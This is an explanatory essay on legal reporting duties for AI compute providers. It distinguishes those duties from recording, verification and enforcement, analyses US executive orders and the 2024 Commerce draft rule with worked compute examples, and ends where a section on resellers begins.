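# Reporting duties of compute providers, and how they differ from verification and enforcement

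## Compute providers and why governments want information from them

A compute provider is a firm that gives customers or its own staff access to large-scale computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest. Since 2023, companies, researchers and governments have proposed legal duties for these firms. Under a reporting duty, a provider must send specified information to an authority when a stated condition is met. Other proposals would require the provider to verify a customer's claims or end the customer's access.

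In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The agreement covers more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, put the rent at $1.25 billion a month, citing Bloomberg. Anthropic told its customers that the chips would improve service for subscribers. The chips are also for training models, according to IDC's market-research note *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026).

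Suppose a tenant in this position uses tens of thousands of the chips to train a new model. The law could require the landlord to tell the government that the training is under way, to check the tenant's account of it, or to stop it if it breaks a rule. Musk has already claimed a private version of that last power for SpaceX, writing that the company reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

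### Chips, clusters and training runs

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power. Most of the compute for AI comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the usual standard for comparison, and Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs. One calculation by a chip is an operation (OP). Operations per second (OP/s) measure a chip's speed, and total operations measure the size of a job. A cluster is a group of accelerators joined by fast connections, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling.

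A workload is any computing job that a customer runs. The two kinds that matter most here are training runs and inference. In a training run, software feeds a model large amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring the errors in its predictions and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce them. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests.

The arithmetic of a large training run explains the size of the clusters. Our World in Data, a publisher of research data, gives the highest estimate for any notable model as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The time that a run takes follows from a simple division:

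time = total OP ÷ (number of chips × OP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it sustains 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, a single chip would need about 74,000 years to do the work, and a cluster of 220,000 about four months. Newer chips are faster, but the computation used to train notable models has also grown, by about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

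The chips must also work closely together. They divide the data, and often the model, among themselves and exchange results after each small step before starting the next, so one slow connection delays them all. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training a large system with the technology of the time required chips in the same physical place. According to reporting that Constantin relays, delays in passing data and mismatched chips hampered SpaceX's attempt to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres before it rented the site out.

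Few developers want to build all this themselves, so many rent. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the business of renting out computing hardware over the internet for customers to run their own software on. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to ready-made services, such as chatbots, from their definition of a compute provider. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a "public cloud" is public in the same sense as a public house, in that it is open to many customers but usually privately owned.

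### Who the providers are

Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon Web Services had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, 2%.

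These figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, and leave out machines that companies keep for their own use. Anthropic also appears on the list, with 2%, although it owns very little of the hardware it uses. Chip ownership is a better guide to who controls AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls firms of this size hyperscalers. Google holds the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

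Ownership still leaves open who uses the chips and on what terms. Providers supply AI developers, the companies that train models, under three arrangements.

**Renting to outsiders.** The provider rents compute to a developer that is a separate business, under a contract. CoreWeave rents to OpenAI this way. Oracle's cloud business also works this way, and it uses most of Oracle's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

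**Serving a closely tied developer.** A provider can also have a stake in its tenant's success. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic and have made significant investments in it. They also buy its models and sell competing ones, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs. A regulator would want much the same information.

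Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories work mostly on machines that their parent companies own. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI compiled its data in early 2026, so a reporting duty that applied only to firms with paying cloud customers would not have covered it.

The last arrangement is too large to treat as an exception. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips being counted.

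| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
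| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own company's |

On the central estimates, the two developers that rent compute account for a little under half of the total. A law covering only providers that rent to outside customers would have missed the rest, though the intervals are wide and the actual split could be quite different.

Firms also switch between using and providing compute. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models, and by mid-2026 was renting capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic is moving from customer towards provider. Under a plan named Anthropic Direct, Forlini reports, it has begun to take five-year leases worth $125.2 billion on computing capacity in data centres that partners will set up and manage for it. Whether Anthropic or the partner is then the "provider" depends on how a law defines the term. Heim and colleagues would close that gap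 by counting in-house use, so that a technology company could not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer.

### Why regulators turn to them

A government that wants to know who is training a very large model can ask the developer, but developers have reasons to disclose little, since the size of a training run is commercially sensitive and may trigger legal obligations. Heim and colleagues note that oversight often relies on what AI companies report about themselves, and that growing incentives to obscure the results may make those reports unreliable. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation. Many of the gaps are for the newest leading models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer discloses nothing, researchers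 have to estimate the figure from other information, such as the hardware used and how long it ran.

Hardware is harder to hide than a training method or a data set. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists four properties that make compute practical to regulate. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Access is excludable because someone can withhold a physical chip, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy. Chips and their use are quantifiable. The supply chain is concentrated, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips and not many more can house them in bulk.

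Outsiders can already estimate the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put it above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The method is less precise for narrower questions. For Google DeepMind alone, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range is two and a half times the bottom, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Google has this information, and any provider that bills by the hour knows how many chips each customer has used and for how long.

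Few firms can also host the largest training runs, far fewer than the banks that report on their customers to financial authorities. One provider typically serves several AI companies, and a regulator could use the size of each customer's usage to identify the few that might matter and leave the rest alone.

The main reason to seek information from compute providers is that it does not come from the developer itself. This is fully true only when the provider has no stake in the developer. When Google reports on a training run at Google DeepMind, the report is a self-report, because Google owns the developer. A provider that has invested in a developer it serves falls somewhere in between, and that conflict of interest affects how much a government should ask of it.

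Geography further narrows the set of relevant providers, because a state can most easily bind those on its own soil. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large public clouds in October 2023 and found data-centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Customers could rent the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, in only two countries, the United States and the Netherlands. For most governments, therefore, the relevant providers were abroad. The count is three years old and omitted private clusters and Google's TPUs, so it is a better guide to the geographic pattern than to present numbers.

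Monitoring compute has limits even when the providers are domestic. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, thousands of times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Training a dangerous specialist model of that size would not stand out from ordinary customers' workloads. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield raise this case themselves, and add that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the computation needed for any given ability, and that giving more people access to commercial information makes leaks more likely.

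### Regulatory intermediaries and the origin of the proposal

Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017) described regulation as a relation among a regulator, a target and an intermediary that helps the regulator influence the target. Private companies can serve as intermediaries. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks keep records on their customers and act against illicit flows of money. Heim and colleagues put compute providers in the same position, with AI companies as the target.

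The idea of using compute providers this way came partly from the industry. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for measures modelled on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who its customers are and who owns them. Egan and Heim (2023) credit Microsoft with the proposal and develop it into a plan for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They start from a gap in export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, and American cloud firms did not have to verify who was renting them.

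Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. They argued that the United States cannot recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can restrict or shut off rented access at any time. Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would identify the customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. The plan covered the development of models but not their later use, and Egan and Heim left in-house computing for further research.

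In 2024 Heim, Egan and six co-authors widened the plan in *Governing Through the Cloud* to cover in-house computing and the running of finished models, and to examine what customers did with the chips as well as who they were. Providers would help secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify some customer claims and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Heim and colleagues offered this as a conceptual model to start a debate, and said that parts of it needed more study before becoming law.

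They treated reporting as separate from these four roles. They thought that in many cases a provider should hand over its records only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. But they thought regulators might want providers to report some things without being asked, such as a large training run.

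## Recording, reporting, verifying and enforcing: four different duties

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As securers, providers post guards at the building, keep the hardware's security updates current and maintain firewalls on the network.

They keep reporting separate, and it can accompany any of these roles. A provider can report a break-in, a customer's usage, a failed check or a suspended account. In Heim and colleagues' diagram of their scheme, record keepers and verifiers both pass information to the regulator, and an enforcer can report a violation, among other actions.

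Customers want security, so providers have commercial reasons to supply it. Recording, reporting, verifying and enforcing are harder to agree on because they make the provider work for the state as well as the customer.

### What the provider must do under each duty

A recording duty only requires a provider to store information about its customers and their use of computing power. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from "active processing", so the provider need not examine what it stores. Providers already hold much of the relevant information because they need it to bill customers, maintain machines and catch fraud. A law would specify what they must keep and for how long. The records can show trends in AI development, connect an account to a real company, and help investigators trace responsibility after an accident.

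A reporting duty requires the provider to send the information to an authority, but not to check it first unless the law says so.

Verifying means testing a claim, such as who a customer is or what its chips are doing, against evidence that does not come from whoever made the claim. Heim and colleagues think that occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky work, and that a law might require continuous monitoring for riskier work. How much a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data is a separate, technical question.

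Enforcement means acting on a breach, and it can be mild or severe. A provider can slow a workload, stop it, reduce the number of chips the customer can use or close the account. Heim and colleagues distinguish enforcement from verification. A provider might cut off a customer based on police intelligence without checking anything itself, or it might discover a breach and leave the response to prosecutors.

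A single training run shows how the four duties differ. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that the law requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that the developer has told its provider it is training several smaller models, each below that threshold.

| Duty | What the provider does | What the authority learns |
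|---|---|---|
| Recording | Stores the contract, the developer's declaration and a log of chip-hours | Nothing, unless it asks |
| Reporting | Notifies the authority that the developer has rented enough chips to pass 10²⁶ operations | What the provider states, true or false |
| Verifying | Compares the declaration with the traffic between the chips, and finds that all 50,000 are working on one job | Nothing, unless the law also requires a report of the result |
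| Enforcing | Suspends the developer's access until it has notified the authority | Nothing directly, though the developer may now send its notice |

A legislature can impose any of these duties without the others. If it required only recording, evidence of the run could stay in the provider's files for years without any official knowing about it. A provider required only to verify could discover that the declaration was false and tell nobody.

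*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, repeats the four roles and argues that record keeping and customer checks could in principle cover inference as well as training, since the same companies supply the computing power for both. It also cites the objection that anyone can download an open-weight model, so a highly capable one need not run at a handful of cloud providers, and controls at those providers become partly obsolete. This limits what any of the four duties could reveal about finished models, but it matters less for training the largest models, which still takes a cluster that few companies can house.

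### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has to specify who reports, about whom, what triggers a report, what it must contain, when it is due, who receives it and what the penalty is for failing to comply. The US Department of Commerce (2024) specified all of these in a proposed rule that would have required American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) firms to report certain training runs by foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rule's AI provisions, as a later presidential notice on govinfo confirms.

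| Part | The Commerce proposal |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Any American firm that rents out computing infrastructure. Foreign resellers report to that firm, which passes their reports on. |
| About whom | Foreign customers, and the people or companies that own or control them |
| Trigger | "Knowledge" of a transaction that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks |
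| Content | The customer's name, address, owners, means of payment and internet addresses; the run's estimated operations, expected start and end dates and type of chip; the measures that protect the model from theft |
| Deadline | 15 calendar days, or 30 for a report that comes through a reseller; 15 days to correct an error after discovering it |
| Recipient | The Department of Commerce |
| Penalty | A civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; for wilful violations, a fine of up to $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both |

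Deciding which company must report takes care when several are involved with the same equipment. In one of the department's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in a third company's building. The company that does the training must report, but the building's owner need not. In another example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing time. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of the specified kind, it must report the investment. This requirement would have covered some of the close ties between providers and developers that do not appear in ordinary rental contracts.

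Which customers a provider must report on can matter more than any threshold. Under a rule that covers only foreign customers, SpaceX would have had nothing to report about Anthropic, its tenant at Colossus 1, however large the training run, because both companies are American.

A government may want both self-reports, in which a developer notifies it about its own run, and third-party reports, in which a provider notifies it about a customer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. About 91% of the collisions reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems, mostly through one central system. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Pilots and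 airlines have little reason to conceal a bird strike, and a second reporter should be more useful where the first would benefit from concealment.

A threshold, a suspicion, an incident or a date can trigger a report. A threshold report follows a measurable fact, such as a training run above 10²⁶ operations. A suspicion report follows the reporter's judgement that something may be wrong, as when a bank reports a customer's transfers. An incident report follows an event, such as the "serious incidents" that must be reported to national regulators under the European Union's AI Act. A calendar report is due on a set date, whatever has happened. The Commerce proposal would also have required a calendar report, in which each provider certified its customer identification programme every year and stated how many foreign accounts it held for customers whose identity it had not verified.

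*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a government which borrows an existing reporting channel for AI also inherits the channel's trigger for reporting. An AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may then go unreported, however severe its consequences. Israel's money-laundering authority adapted its trigger, instructing the businesses that report to it to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes gives rise to suspicion. A borrowed incident channel would never reveal a training run that goes to plan, because such a run is not an incident.

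*U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that "knowledge" in the Commerce proposal covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. Wilful blindness can be enough to prove such awareness. A provider would not have had to report a vague suspicion. Measuring a customer's compute use would not have been enough either, because the provider had to know something about the model the customer was training. The department left the technical conditions defining such a model to later rules.

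A report's contents depend on what the reporter knows by the deadline. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission treats AI incident reporting as a series of filings. The initial report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final one covers root causes. The paper warns that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The Commerce list is more specific. Payment details, internet addresses and the type of chip are in the provider's own files, but the expected end date and the customer's precautions against theft of the model would have to come largely from the customer, even though the provider would have signed for all of the information.

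The 15-day deadline was short enough to be useful. A very large training run lasts months, and signing the contract could count as the reportable transaction, so the notice might have arrived before training began. But under the draft, the 15 days could run from either the transaction or the provider's knowledge of it. If they ran from the transaction, a provider could have missed the deadline before learning there was anything to report.

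Reports need not go to the provider's own government. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on customers in allied countries to the customers' own governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. Their concern was privacy law, since the European Court of Justice had already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data between the EU and the United States.

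Penalties can encourage reporting or discourage it. Egan and Heim recount that compliance with American bank-reporting rules was low until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems combine learning from accidents with punishing those responsible, because fear of a fine deters people from reporting what went wrong. India's AI guidelines accordingly propose a national incident database to which people can report without threat of penalty. That reasoning fits accidents better than large training runs, because a provider that reports a customer's run admits no fault. A penalty for failing to report therefore gives the provider no reason to withhold information.

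Wei and Heim also include what the authority does after it receives a report, which drafters can easily forget. It might share the information with industry, publish it, order an audit or take regulatory action. If the authority has no plan for any of these, a report can go unread even when the provider has complied fully.

### Answering a request

A provider that hands over files in response to a warrant is not reporting, because the authority starts the exchange and has to know enough to ask. In 2022 the US government used its intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, according to figures that Heim and colleagues cite. Under a reporting duty, Microsoft would have had to recognize for itself that something about a customer required a report, and send it without being asked.

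The Commerce proposal used both methods. Providers would have reported training runs without being asked, but produced their written procedures for identifying customers only on request, within ten days. After receiving a report, the department could also have asked for more detail about the run and expected an answer within 15 days.

A request may be enough when the government already has a suspect, and it intrudes less on privacy because officials see only the files they ask for. It is of little use against a developer the government does not know about. Either method depends on what the provider has kept, since a warrant for deleted usage logs yields nothing. The proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after a customer closed an account or last used it.

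### Two meanings of "verification"

People use "verification" both for a provider's checks on its customer and for a government's checks on the provider. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes both for American export controls, under the single heading of "end-user verification". Its enhanced know-your-customer checks require an exporter to collect a buyer's ownership records and screen the buyer against government lists of restricted parties. Its compliance audits have an accredited outsider review whether the exporter did this properly. Evidence that a buyer is a legitimate business does little to establish that the exporter checked its buyers, and vice versa.

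A government can have either kind of verification without the other. A provider may check its customers carefully without anyone checking the provider, or its paperwork may pass an audit while a front company with forged documents trains a model undetected. Heim and colleagues want both kinds, and argue that checking providers would become more necessary if providers screened developers. They suggest spot checks, and a register of chip sales that officials could compare with a provider's account of its hardware. The Commerce proposal would have let the department inspect a provider's procedures, assess its compliance each year and request an audit.

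Some procedures called audits are closer to reporting. Avellar and Grunewald's "compute provisioning audit" would establish how much computing power a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The provider compiles the logs and multiplies the chips' peak speed by their number, the time in use and the share of peak speed achieved. It then compares the result with its own bills and submits the totals twice a year. This is a scheduled report with supporting documents until somebody outside the company examines the logs. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on material from the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify it.

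One definition of verification is obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. This sets a demanding standard for the result but doesn't specify where the information must come from. A definition that instead requires evidence independent of the person making the claim is easier to apply, but it guarantees less because independent evidence can be weak.

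*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for a treaty, discusses reporting by cloud providers under the heading "Verification". The heading makes sense if the authority also receives reports from developers, because it can then check a developer's figure for chip-hours against the provider's figure for the same run. This works only if the provider took its figure from its own meters, since a number copied from the developer's application form would just repeat the developer's claim.

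### Hard cases

Suppose a provider must report a foreign customer's name, and an employee looks at the director's passport before filing. Only copying the passport number into a form is recording, while inspecting the passport for signs of forgery or confirming it with the state that issued it is verification, even if the same employee files the report minutes later. The Commerce proposal required providers that relied on documents to explain how they would establish that the documents were valid. It also required whoever filed a report on a training run to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". A careful company will not sign such a statement about a stranger without checking, so a certification clause can create a good deal of verification work even in a law that mentions only reporting.

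Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are harder to classify because they span several of these duties. Heim and colleagues discuss KYC under record keeping, as a way to connect accounts with legal entities, and under verification, as another name for checking identity. Egan and Heim's list of possible KYC requirements includes collecting directors' names, checking them against government registers, monitoring usage, reporting high-risk customers and denying service. The identification programme in the Commerce proposal also combined collecting, checking and storing information, and each provider had to set out when it would refuse or close an account.

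KYC thus includes both recording and verifying customer information. Verifying means comparing what the customer supplied with evidence from another source. A law that simply requires "KYC" does not specify whether the provider must make that comparison.

Suspicion reports and verification both require judgement, but only verification requires a conclusion. A bank officer who reports an odd series of transfers has weighed some evidence, but can leave the authorities to decide what it shows. South Korea's guidance for financial firms goes further and makes a concern that an AI incident may occur sufficient grounds for a report. This removes the firm's decision about whether the concern is serious enough to pass on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes this as reporting without any intervening judgement by the firm, which seems too strong,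 since having a concern is already a judgement.

Egan and Heim's "high-risk" profile mixes facts with suspicions. A provider could use software to check whether a customer is on an American sanctions list or has internet addresses in a country of concern. It would need trained staff to judge whether the customer has "strong links" to such a country or an unclear source of funding.

Heim and colleagues also describe one mechanism as both verification and the most basic form of enforcement. A provider would withhold the chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The developer does the reporting, while the provider verifies that the notice exists and enforces the rule by withholding the chips until it sees proof. A law could separate these steps, for instance by having the provider check for the proof and tell the government, rather than withhold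 the chips, if there is none. Export licences can involve the same combination of checking and refusing.

A genuine receipt shows only that the government has received a notice, not that the notice describes the run accurately. If the receipt comes from the developer, the provider needs a way to confirm with the issuing office that it is genuine.

The four duties are hardest to apply when a provider is its own customer. Google can record what Google DeepMind does with its chips as easily as it records an outsider's work, and it can report on itself. Verification by the provider loses most of its value, because the claim and the evidence come from the same company. Internal auditors might catch an employee's mistake, but they cannot give the government independent evidence. A company that halts its own unlawful run is complying with the law, not enforcing it. Only checks by the state, or by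 an auditor that answers to it, remain fully effective.

In-house computing is common among the leading developers, and Heim and colleagues have the same worry about close partnerships between providers and developers. Both partners profit from rapid progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny and a possible whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they would also require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, which a government could make a condition of the provider's operating licence.

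### What a report establishes by itself

When a provider reports that a customer is training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the authority knows that the provider made that statement on a certain date. Neither the provider nor officials can then claim not to have known about the run. The provider is also liable if it knew the statement was false. The Commerce proposal cited an existing American statute under which anyone who wilfully makes a false statement to a federal department faces up to five years in prison.

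The report does not establish that the figure is right. The threat of prison encourages honesty only if the company thinks somebody might discover a lie, and the chance of discovery currently looks small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm reported training compute or to check that developers have disclosed every relevant run. The same paper credits Executive Order 14110 with showing that reporting by cloud providers is operationally feasible. That claim is too strong for reports on foreign customers, because the Commerce rule was still a draft when the order lapsed.

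A missing report is even harder to interpret, because the authority cannot tell whether there was no large run, the provider failed to notice one, or the provider chose not to report it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that investigators could still learn something when a cloud provider does not report a violation. The provider should usually detect a violation on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would. If it reports the violation, that points to the customer as the violator. If it doesn't and the violation later comes to light, the provider may be complicit. This inference holds only if the provider was in a position to see the violation, and a provider with no duty to look for violations may have missed it.

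## Reports triggered by size: American rules for large clusters and training runs

The American rules for compute providers began as a measure against hackers. Between 2021 and 2024, the government extended them to AI through two executive orders and two draft regulations.

### The 2021 order on foreign customers

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain it through the courts. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose two sets of regulations. One would require American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder and keep records of names,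 addresses, payments and logins. The other would let the Secretary order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a single foreign person or for people in a whole country.

These are duties to verify, record and enforce. The order contained no reporting duty.

Trump drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives a president power over transactions involving a foreign interest during a declared national emergency. Barack Obama had declared one over cyberattacks in 2015. Because of this legal basis, the order and the later rules built on it dealt only with foreign customers.

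Commerce asked for public input in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It did not publish a draft until January 2024, two and a half years past the deadline, and by then a second order had extended the task to cover AI.

### The 2023 order: developers, clusters and foreign training runs

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 contained three reporting duties. The table is based on the text in the Federal Register (2023) and gives the thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own.

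| Who reports | Trigger | Content | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of powerful general-purpose models | Training above 10²⁶ OP, or above 10²³ OP if the data are mainly biological sequences | Training plans, security measures, who holds the finished model, results of safety tests | Defense Production Act |
| Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | Peak speed of 10²⁰ OP/s, in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Defense Production Act |
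| American IaaS providers | A foreign customer's training run above 10²⁶ OP, on a cluster that meets the test in the row above | The customer's identity and the existence of the run | IEEPA |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act applies to domestic firms, and Biden used it to make them report on themselves. The order relied on IEEPA to require reports about others. In a letter to Congress, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), Biden tied the IEEPA provisions to the same cyber emergency as the 2021 order.

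Neither law therefore required compute providers to report on American customers. SpaceX would have had to report the Colossus 1 cluster but not name its tenant, though Anthropic, as a developer, would have had to report its own training runs. The cluster duty also covered companies such as Meta that build clusters for their own use.

The speed threshold was ambiguous because the order did not say which numerical precision to use. A speed of 10²⁰ OP/s takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about half as many at 8-bit precision. The test for foreign runs had a larger gap because a run had to pass both thresholds. The developer in the earlier example, with 50,000 H100s for 90 days, would exceed 10²⁶ operations, but at 16-bit precision its cluster would reach only half the required speed. A foreign customer could have avoided a report by renting a smaller cluster for longer,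 at least until the Secretary of Commerce replaced the test.

### The January 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft that combined the 2021 order with the foreign-customer provisions of the 2023 order. The draft contained all four kinds of duty. The bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains the choices behind it.

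| Element | What the provider would have had to do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Collect and store names, addresses, owners, payment details and internet addresses | Recording |
| Identity check | Confirm who a foreign customer and its owners are before opening an account | Verifying |
| Failed identity check | Refuse, restrict, monitor or close the account, under rules the provider writes in advance | Enforcing |
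| Foreign resellers | Make them run the same checks, and drop those that do not | Verifying and enforcing |
| Training report | Notify Commerce of a foreign customer's large training run | Reporting |
| Annual certification | Describe its procedures, its customer base and its unverified accounts | Reporting |
| Inspection | Hand over its written procedures on request and undergo assessments | Verification of the provider by the state |
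| Special measures | Block or restrict foreign customers that the Secretary names | Enforcing |

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, opposed almost every element. Most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses.

### Customer identification

Under the Department of Commerce draft, a provider had to form "a reasonable belief" that it knew the true identity of each foreign customer. It also had to identify any individual who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Each provider could design checks to suit its size and risks, using documents or other methods. The 2021 order had called for national identification numbers, but the department left them out after commenters convinced it that checking them would be too burdensome.

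The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) first objected to the definition of IaaS. The draft covered services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", a term it did not define. The preamble counted proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, as IaaS. The coalition replied that customers of such networks cannot run their own software on them in any meaningful way. It warned that, on a broad reading, a company that hosts blogs would have to identify every blogger. It also pointed out that the department's low estimate was 25 affected providers, while the census category that best fits the definition contains more than 17,000 businesses.

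This complaint has merit, because the department's commentary goes further than its own definition. But it matters little for AI, since renting out servers full of accelerators is IaaS under any interpretation. A minimum size would have exempted the blog hosts while still covering every large training run.

The draft exempted American customers from identity checks. The coalition argued that providers would have to check them anyway, because a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without identifying all of them. The text supports this, since it required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. The coalition proposed that for business-scale services, an American internet address, an American billing address or the customer's own statement should be enough to show that a customer was American, and that mass-market services should be exempt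 from the rules. Addresses and statements are trivial to fake, so the proposal would have let the foreign hackers targeted by the 2021 order avoid identity checks along with honest customers.

According to the coalition, the department allowed 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check. The coalition countered with a survey of global banks, in which one customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. Bank reviews are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents one small server. They are more relevant to a company with several layers of owners that wants thousands of chips, but a provider has few such customers, and each pays enough to make a $4,500 check negligible.

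The coalition also doubted that the checks would work. It cited the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks of this kind "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. Hackers can use stolen identities or go through the computers of innocent third parties. The committee had seen no rigorous studies comparing the possible policies, so its conclusion is expert opinion, but the department offered no studies either. The argument is also weaker for AI training. A hacker needs a cheap server for a few days, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed. That is too expensive to charge to a stolen credit card, so a well-funded front company would be a more realistic danger.

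A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification programme if it had a good programme of its own for detecting abuse. The coalition liked the idea but objected that the draft set no timetable for decisions and let the department withdraw an exemption at any time. Exempt providers would still have had to file training reports.

### Resellers

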